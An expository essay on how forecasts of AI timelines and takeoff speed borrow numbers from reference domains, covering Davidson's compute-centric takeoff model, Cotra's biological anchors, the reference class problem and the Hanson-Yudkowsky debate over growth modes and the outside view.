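# How forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff choose their reference domain

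## Where a forecast relies on a past case

An AI *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. *Takeoff* is the period of progress from one advanced milestone to a much higher one, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. A forecaster may expect AI to reach the first milestone late and then progress very quickly, or the reverse. Much of the interest in both comes from the prospect that AI will do AI research, so that each advance helps bring about the next.

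Published forecasts differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive during 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median answer from AI academics was 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

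Nobody has seen a takeoff from start to finish, so forecasters take a rate, a threshold or a curve from something they can observe, such as the human brain, AI's recent progress or the decades electricity took to spread. The past case, field or trend they take it from is the forecast's *reference domain*.

### The milestones

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made the job a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every person now doing the work. Davidson admits that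 the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and the transformation might already be under way by 50%. The 20% is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world economy's annual output of about $100 trillion pays for labor.

Another pair of milestones can come from output growth, such as world output growing at 5% a year and then at 30%. Economists can easily measure the years between them, but bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy might hold growth down for years while the AI itself improved explosively.

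Other forecasts base their milestones on work inside AI companies. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI that a company could run, on 5% of its computing power, as 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition includes carrying out experiments but not choosing them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a somewhat weaker milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which AI reaches when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

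Superintelligence lies well above all of these. Davidson defines it as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at practically every cognitive task. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a more definite threshold, requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on a skill scale and the best scored 130, superintelligence would begin at 190. No such scale exists for cognitive work in general, so the definition already borrows the width of the human range as its unit.

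### Effective compute

Several forecasts are based on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Suppose a company trains one model in 2020 with 10²⁴ FLOP and another in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms that are ten times as efficient. Training compute has grown tenfold, but effective compute has grown a hundredfold, because the second run is equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2020 algorithms.

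The quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson uses this to treat takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is the *effective FLOP gap*, the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and the speed is how fast effective compute grows. If the gap were a factor of 100 and effective compute grew tenfold every year, takeoff would last two years.

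This approach requires Davidson to assume that some quantity of compute, however large, would have been enough to build human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. It also requires a measure of capability, because to say that new software is ten times as efficient, someone must decide when an old model and a new one are equally capable. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, acknowledges this problem and increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

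### Four ways of using the past

People often call very different methods "the outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists what colleagues had meant by the phrase, including statistics on past cases, deference to experts, and the mere feeling that an idea sounds too strange. Four methods matter most for AI timelines.

In *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster collects past cases similar enough to the present one, called the *reference class*, and uses the frequency of a result among them as its probability. For example, if 10 of 40 ambitious technical goals succeeded within twenty years, a new goal of that kind gets a 25% chance of doing the same. The method needs a fair number of closely similar cases, and how to choose the class is disputed.

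Kokotajlo describes an *analogy* as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. The obvious example is the human brain, a single working instance of general intelligence. A forecaster can estimate how much computation the brain performs and ask when computers will match it. But one case gives no range, so the forecaster cannot tell from the brain alone whether other routes to intelligence would need a thousand times more computation or a thousand times less.

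*Trend extrapolation* continues AI's own history. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a simple extrapolation of leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The same passage includes the caveat that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. This caveat relies on a reference class, and trend forecasts usually end up relying on one too, because whether to trust a trend depends on how similar trends have ended.

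A *causal model* describes a mechanism in equations and uses past data to set the numbers in them. One example is Thomas Kwa's model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is small enough to follow by hand. Let *f* be the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers then concentrate on the remaining 1 − *f*, which multiplies effective research labor by 1/(1 − *f*), so it doubles when AI does half the tasks and grows tenfold when AI does nine-tenths. The extra labor improves software, better software raises effective compute, and higher effective compute raises *f*. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa calls their values "basically educated guesses", gathered from other forecasters' models and from asking around. A forecaster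 who uses a causal model therefore still borrows, but the borrowing is spread over several parameters that a reader can inspect individually.

### Where the borrowing enters a model

Every forecaster has to choose which quantity to extend. Candidates include effective compute, revenue, *time horizon* (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate) and *coding uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that forecasters tend to extend whatever is easiest to measure. An AI's ability to fine-tune a small, old language model is weak evidence that it could coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Epoch AI proposes tracking a list of more than sixty actual research tasks instead.

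Someone must then decide what level of the quantity counts as arrival. Epoch AI describes how forecasters choose the level of compute that would match top researchers as "vibes", and choosing a threshold for task length has been similarly difficult. In Lifland and Jurkovic's joint forecast, Lifland's central estimate of the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs was ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. These estimates differ by a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings. Both forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, so this disagreement alone moves the forecast date by more than two years. The choice of threshold matters less for coding uplift. Kokotajlo puts the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20-fold, and the AI Futures Project's full model has a median of 32-fold. The group extrapolates "uplift minus one", which Kokotajlo expects to double every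 five months, so the choice between 19 and 31 moves the date by less than four months.

The shape of the curve can matter more than either. Every doubling takes equally long under exponential growth, but under *superexponential* growth each takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *T* months, the infinite series takes *T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*, so a curve that begins with a six-month doubling goes to infinity within five years. Kwa found that changing only the parameter for this shape in the AI Futures Project's model could shift the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

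Past data can narrow the choice of curve somewhat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight-line, hyperbolic and other curves to four measures of capability, tested each curve on data withheld from the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Reasoning models drove the acceleration. But the same speed-up can be extrapolated in more than one way. Kokotajlo leaned toward attributing the speed-up since 2024 to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training that they could not keep expanding at that pace. If so, the acceleration is real, but the long-run curve may still be an ordinary exponential.

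The last place a forecast relies on a past case is in estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Software is only one factor in effective compute, so to double overall progress on its own, it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labor. The labor needed also keeps rising as researchers use up the easy ideas, and Cotra estimates that it is now around ten times as much.

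The doubling in that chain is measured, but the square root is an assumption from economics. So is the size of the allowance for harder ideas, which forecasters have had to estimate from the history of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside forecasters therefore have a new headline figure to fit their models to, but little of the detail they would need to replace the borrowed assumptions.

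### One AI, three reference domains

A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference domain. Three forecasters agree that an AI in January 2030 succeeds half the time at research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They also agree that it is about as good at AI research overall as an ordinary researcher, and that a tenth of firms use it.

One forecast extends a doubling trend. The AI's time horizon has been doubling every six months, and the forecaster supposes that an AI with a horizon of 2,048 hours, about one working year, would equal the best human researcher. Going from 8 hours to 2,048 hours takes eight doublings, or four years, so the forecaster expects an AI to reach that level in January 2034.

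Her colleague distrusts task length and bases the forecast on a board game instead. Programs for that game took ten years to go from the level of an ordinary player to beating the champion. The AI has just matched the ordinary researcher, so the colleague expects it to match the best one in January 2040.

The third forecaster studies how technologies spread. An earlier invention took forty years to go from a tenth of firms to nine-tenths, along a symmetrical S-shaped curve. If AI follows the same curve, half of firms will use it in 2050 and nine-tenths in January 2070.

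The trend forecaster can also move her own date without leaving her reference domain, by changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 doublings × 6 months = 48 months | January 2034 |
| Arrival level: 16 working years instead of one | 12 doublings × 6 months = 72 months | January 2036 |
| Shape: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 6 × (1 − 0.9⁸) / 0.1 ≈ 34 months | November 2032 |
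| Feedback: AI doubles the pace of progress from January 2032 | 4 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 36 months | January 2033 |

The 2034 and 2040 forecasts contradict each other, since both are for when AI will equal the best human researcher. The 2070 forecast is compatible with either because it concerns the use of AI rather than its ability. An AI could match the best researcher in 2034 and still be absent from half of all firms fifteen years later. Davidson's milestones are also about what AI could readily do, and his model leaves out delays between developing an AI and deploying it.

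AI's use and its ability affect each other. In Davidson's model, AI that does more of the economy's work raises output, which pays for larger training runs, so slow adoption could delay gains in ability by reducing the funds for training. But the Automated Coder milestone requires only one adopter, the leading AI company, and a curve fitted to adoption across all firms is weak evidence about how quickly that company will use its own product.

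## The problem of choosing among reference classes

The leading AI company is a firm, a software business, and the maker of the product in question, and each of these groups adopts new tools at a different rate. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome differs from class to class, and a forecaster cannot choose a class from the frequencies alone. John Venn wrote about the problem in 1866, Hans Reichenbach in 1949, and Alan Hájek in 2007.

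*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a rodeo at which 99% of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10% of the Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. The problem is to estimate the probability that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, failed to pay. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout at the rodeo, so there are no data for the narrowest class, and the rates for Scouts and Canadians lead to different estimates.

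Each similarity a forecaster requires makes the class smaller, and a class of people identical to Alfred would be empty. Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter rule, that a class is good enough only if no way of dividing it further would change the frequency, but nobody can check that with a finite amount of data. In the rodeo example, everyone agrees on who is a Scout, whereas AI forecasters also have to decide what the cases are and how to count them.

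### The evidence for the outside view

Psychologists nevertheless have good evidence that people consult past cases too little. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take the *inside view* when they forecast from the plan for the case at hand, and the *outside view*, in the original sense of the phrase, when they use reference class forecasting.

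Kahneman had seen the difference in 1976, on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum about judgment and decision-making. He asked a colleague how other such teams had fared. In the original account, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes, the colleague's answer implied a 50% chance of failure, and seven to ten years of work for a team that succeeded. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. In a later telling in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the failure rate as 40% and concedes that his colleague's informal survey fell short of scientific standards. The most famous success of the outside view therefore relied on a rough reference class that one man recalled from memory.

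In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half had finished by then. In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience to the prediction.

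The thesis data also give a reason not to rely on the past alone. The students' estimates correlated at 0.77 with their actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. Forecasting the group average of 55.5 days for every student would remove the bias but ignore these differences. Multiplying each student's estimate by 1.6 would probably do better, because it uses both the student's plan and the group's record.

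*Planning Fallacy* describes two studies that became standard examples in the argument over AI. In the first, people who had made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had only given a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. In the second, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When the researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too.

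Deadlines help explain why the past is such a good guide here. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about three-quarters of their projects on the due date. The next essay will also have a due date, and the student will probably respond to it the same way, but AI has no comparable deadline.

### Growth modes, prophecies and the origin of life

The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to technology in a mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005). He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI.

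Hanson then suggested using the class of predictions about events that the predictor had called unlike anything before. One could count how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that anyone who proposes this class already has a good idea of the result. He asked why one should not use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

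Hanson's main contribution was a different reference class, the *growth modes* of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He treated history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. One version of his model summed the modes. He preferred a version that combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). Setting *a* to 1 gives the sum, a larger *a* makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual.

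| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred curve |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | (absent) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The last row comes from assuming that the next jump in growth speed will be as large as one of the earlier ones. In the preferred curve, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by these ratios gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, the "1-2 weeks" that Yudkowsky later quoted.

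The precision depends on the choice of curve. The simple sum fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but it allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had earlier given a range of one month to four years.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that growth might speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would then double every week to every month. But 15 years divided by those factors is three weeks to three months. A range of roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached.

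Hanson did not regard the pattern as a law. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, a series of posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as it had. The two disagreed most about whether a single hand-built AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

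By 2010, a contributor to the forum Less Wrong who wrote as "taw" had used another reference class, beliefs in the coming of a new world. Taw placed belief in a *singularity*, here meaning explosive growth in machine intelligence, in this class and argued that people should dismiss it because such beliefs had a success rate of 0%.

A commenter in *Meta question here* pointed out that the method behind Taw's reference class works against any developing technology. If you pick the technology's most novel property and collect earlier promises of that property, almost none will have come true. A run of failures also doesn't imply a probability of zero. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from ignorance of the true rate, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% after a hundred failed prophecies.

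Another difference is that Taw counted beliefs, while Hanson counted events. Prophets' poor record is a reason to discount what people say about a coming new world, but it has little bearing on whether growth will speed up. Farming and industry sped up growth without anyone needing to predict that they would.

Yudkowsky (2010) replied to both of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to pick a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which he saw as the two earlier great changes in how the world produces complex, well-adapted things. Anyone who had expected the past pattern to continue before either change would have been badly wrong.

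He offered this comparison mainly to show how easy such comparisons are to make. After a sudden takeoff by one AI, people could say how much it resembled the origin of life. If the whole world economy sped up instead, they could cite the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happened, they could cite the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky called the exchange *reference class tennis*, since each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The 2010 post helped to spread the phrase, which had already appeared in a Less Wrong comment thread.

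Yudkowsky's larger complaint was that people used "outside view" to stop an argument. Hanson had predicted in 2008 that people would make excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception, and had compared them to those who thought the old rules did not apply to dot-com companies.

Hanson replied in the comments that the charge was unfair, because he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and the growth projection was only one of his responses. He also regarded inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Forecasters use features of widely known value toward the outside end, and internal concepts and longer chains of inference toward the inside end. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so. Another commenter distinguished refusing to hear an argument from predicting that it will be weak.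 The second describes Hanson more fairly, but his prediction still put anyone with a causal argument under suspicion before they had made it.

### When past cases are enough

The homework studies support the conclusion that people should check how similar cases turned out, but Taw's argument depends on the much stronger claim that a forecaster who has found a reference class should ignore everything else. Yudkowsky's 2010 post accepts the stronger claim for homework, where predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar ones. This comparison suggests four conditions under which past cases justify a prediction without further argument.

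A reference class needs many cases, because a forecaster with only a few cannot see how much they vary. Yudkowsky's class has only two earlier members. Hanson's has four growth modes and three jumps between them, and his series contains only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had modelled the same history, thought the data were so poor that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

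The same causes must also operate in the old cases and the new one. Yudkowsky's example in the 2008 debate was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He would not have bet against someone who extended it from 2008 to 2015, when the same sort of engineers would be doing the same sort of work. But human thinking is one of the causes of Moore's law, so he saw no reason for the old rate to hold once much faster minds were designing the chips.

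Hanson answered that things are similar or dissimilar only for a particular purpose. A hammer and a mask may be alike as wall decorations but not as tools. He took his concepts from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on many other cases. Yudkowsky replied that putting farming, industry and AI in one class already requires a causal judgment about what they share. That seems right, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's own class of life and human design.

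Hanson did have a causal argument. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and machines that could do human work would relieve the shortage of labor, because factories can turn out machines much faster than families and schools can raise workers. That is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it does not imply a doubling time of two weeks. To get that number, Hanson has to assume that the next jump in growth will resemble the earlier ones. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern, though it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

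Claiming that the causes have changed is also easy. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, argues that AI has made obsolete the historical base rates for what one person can achieve, and that people should plan their careers accordingly. The post may be right, but the dot-com enthusiasts also thought that the old rates no longer applied. Someone who makes this claim should name the cause that has changed and show that the old rate depended on it.

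A forecaster should choose a reference class before knowing the answer. Yudkowsky's test in 2005 was whether one could open a statistical paper and look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Planners of large construction projects can often look this up, because records of earlier projects exist before anyone proposes the new one. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to supplement traditional methods with reference class forecasting. But in the AI dispute, each participant proposed a class after forming a view. A class chosen that way may still be a good one, but its agreement with the participant's view is not evidence for that view.

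The last condition is success on held-out cases, which the forecaster did not use to find the pattern. Roth and Tolbert show why this test is so useful when there are many predictions. If two models give very different risks for a large group of hospital patients, that group is a reference class, and its actual outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. The two models cannot stay equally well supported while disagreeing about many people. A single event doesn't allow this test, but a takeoff forecast usually implies something about other periods or nearer dates that forecasters can check.

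Two tests of this kind apply to Hanson's pattern. The first leaves out industry and predicts its speed from the earlier jumps. The hunting economy grew about 152 times as fast as brains, and the farming economy grew 246 times as fast as the hunting economy. Applied to farming's 909-year doubling time, these factors predict that industry should double every 3.7 to 6.0 years. This is close to the 6.3 years of the preferred curve, but that figure is an estimate of the doubling time that growth was approaching. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years, so the predicted growth is two and a half to four times too fast.

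The second test compares the preferred curve with growth since the paper was published. In that curve, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate should then have been halfway between theirs, with output doubling about every 12.5 years. World output has instead grown by about 3% a year since 2000, which doubles it in about 23 years. Two decades are a short part of a two-million-year series, and the miss does not rule out a later jump, but it does count against the curve that produced the estimate of one to two weeks. Hanson's later defence in *The Great Cycle Rule* is more modest, arguing that people cannot be very sure of patterns at this scale but would be crazy to ignore them.

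The classes differ widely on the four conditions:

| Reference class | Number of cases | Same causes? | Fixed before the answer? | Success on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's earlier essays | Many across students | Yes, including the deadline | Yes | Good |
| Beliefs in a coming new world | Many | Doubtful, since most were religious prophecies | No | Untested |
| Growth modes | Four modes, three jumps | Disputed | Partly: historians already used the three human eras, but Hanson added brains | Mixed |
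| Origin of life and of human design | Two | Disputed | No | Untested |

None of the reference classes in the AI dispute is nearly as good as the essays. Hanson's is the best of them, mainly because he stated it precisely enough for someone to find it wrong. An analogy of this quality can suggest that a possibility deserves attention and supply a rough number when nothing better exists, but it cannot justify ignoring other arguments.

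### Three proposed remedies

Yudkowsky's remedy was to study the causes directly. In the 2008 debate he distinguished problems by how well people understand their parts. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has flown one, because they can predict each part precisely. For essays and building projects, the record of similar cases predicts the outcome better than a plan does. For something new, where the underlying causes have changed, he thought neither method would work and recommended what he called the *weak inside view*. The forecaster pictures the causal process but draws only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments heavily favour one side. One such conclusion is that technology should advance faster if engineers thought a million times as fast.

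This approach avoids reference class tennis, but it does not give a date. Yudkowsky accepted that he could say "things should speed up here" but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. A forecaster who wants a date has to go back to past cases for numbers, as Kwa did, though each parameter then has a smaller and more familiar reference class. For example, economists have measured how output depends on labor in many industries, but nobody has a set of past takeoffs to study.

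The weak inside view also lacks a track record. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which people had used both it and extrapolation to make predictions across a change in causes. He cited the first self-replicating molecule as an event that no one could have predicted by extrapolating earlier trends, but he did not claim that he would have predicted it from the chemistry either. The example shows that extrapolation can fail badly, but it is not evidence that causal reasoning would have succeeded.

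A second remedy is to use several reference classes. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser proposed "model combination and adjustment", in which the forecaster builds several models from different classes, weights them, and adjusts the result. This keeps the forecast from depending entirely on one bad comparison, and some AI forecasts now combine several trends in a similar way.

Averaging across reference classes requires weights, and it is hard to know how to choose them. Suppose that three reference classes give chances of 1%, 30% and 80% for a sudden jump in economic growth this century. Equal weights give an average of 37%. Putting 80% of the weight on the first class and splitting the rest equally gives 12%, while favouring the last class to the same degree gives 67%. Even with equal weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities lowers the answer from 37% to 21%. A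 forecaster could also tilt the result by adding two more classes that closely resemble a favourite. Forecasters can therefore still argue over which classes to include and how to weight them, but they must at least write down how much they trust each one.

Weather forecasters can learn how to weight their models by scoring each one on thousands of past days. AI forecasters have only one takeoff to predict, so they mostly choose the weights for their reference classes by intuition. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo criticises a common version of this practice, in which people take some outside views, add an inside view if they feel expert enough, and average them by intuition. He says that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, did not recommend this, and that the tournaments do not support it. Weighting several classes by intuition may still be better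 than picking one by intuition, but the evidence from the tournaments does not apply to it.

Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they mean. Ajeya Cotra's timelines model appeared both on his list of outside views and on a matching list of inside views. He roughly estimated that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class at all. He mainly worried that people were using the evidence for reference class forecasting, which is good in its proper place, to support very different methods.

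The advice does not include a way to choose a class, but it makes the choice visible, because a listener who hears "I am using a reference class" can ask which class it is and how many cases it contains. One reviewer objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give them up. The reviewer understood tabooing a word as setting it aside for a while to remember what it was for, and added that a listener could just ask what the speaker means. Kokotajlo called the milder version of the advice very sensible but stood by the stronger one.

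Another reader kept using both terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. But this reader agreed with Kokotajlo that calling Hanson's argument about growth modes an "outside view" overstated the strength of its reasoning.

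## Forecasts anchored to compute and the human brain

The oldest quantitative forecasts of human-level AI come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who all based their dates on the number of operations the human brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Moravec forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each forecast that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

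The brain is a useful reference because it proves that a certain amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence. If a brain can do science with 10¹⁵ operations a second, a computer of that speed could do it too, given the right program. But matching the brain's speed does not produce the program. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives 10¹⁵ FLOP a second as a standard estimate for the brain. When he wrote it, a chip with a tenth of that speed rented for a dollar an hour, so matching the brain's speed cost about $10 an hour, but human-level AI did not exist.

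### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors* (Bio Anchors) estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

The simplest version of this idea fails. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Google used about three times as much compute, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and PaLM was far less capable than a 30-year-old. Either neural networks learn much less efficiently than people do, or evolution had already done much of the brain's training.

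Cotra allowed for both by taking a weighted average of several anchors. The most extreme was all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), notes that this estimate counted only nematodes, because these worms are so numerous that including other animals would barely change the total. For the central anchors, Cotra based the size of the network on the brain and the amount of training on machine learning. That amount depends on the *horizon length*, roughly how long the AI must think or act on each training example. A year has about 30 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from a second to a year raises the training requirement by about 7.5 *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. The extreme anchors largely cancel out, and Alexander found that keeping only the middle one, a brain-sized network with a horizon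 of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

Even estimating the size of the network required a second comparison, because an artificial network might use computation more or less efficiently than a brain does. Cotra guessed that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reproduced in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these reference points would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they were poor evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

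The objection looks sound, though its effect on the date is modest. In Cotra's forecast, effective compute at first grew by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so an error of one order of magnitude moves the date by about three years.

### Davidson's full takeoff model

Davidson kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement but dropped her assumption that hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates. In his *full takeoff model*, they improve faster as research spending rises, and AI begins to do part of the research before it can do everything.

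The model starts from the training requirement. Cotra's median for "transformative AI", which would speed up economic growth about tenfold, was 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson raised this to 10³⁶ because AI that can do all cognitive tasks is a harder target. He set the effective FLOP gap between that AI and one that can do 20% of tasks at four orders of magnitude, so the latter needs 10³². The model interpolates between these two points for other shares of tasks. Half of all tasks takes about 10³³·⁷.

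At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and then the share of tasks that AI can now do. Automation in the wider economy raises output, which pays for more chips. Automation of research speeds up both chip design and algorithms. Automating a share *f* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *f*), a factor that also appears in Kwa's model. Plentiful AI labor could raise the multiplier further, up to the cube of that factor, at which point the tasks AI cannot do limit output. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8.

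In the model, investment speeds up when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake up". World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips that goes to the largest training run triples annually until it reaches a cap. Spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year and on software research by 25%, and the model converts this spending into progress using an equation for diminishing returns. Davidson based some of these rates on wartime munitions production and on American defense and space research after the Second World War, so the model's speed depends partly on the history of mobilization, even though its threshold comes from the brain.

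Davidson first calculated a takeoff of 8 years, assuming a gap of four orders of magnitude and human investment alone. The estimate rose to 12 years when he modelled that investment in more detail, with more bottlenecks, and fell to 5 when he added AI automation. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, which gave a median of about 3 years. This was shorter partly because he resampled inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

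Davidson's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2070. Cotra's framework gave a median of 2053 with the same range of training requirements. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, his median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

### Evidence for the size of the gap

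Davidson describes his evidence for the gap as weak. The largest training run by mid-2022 had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if doing all tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap cannot exceed about 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also judges that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the maximum to nine.

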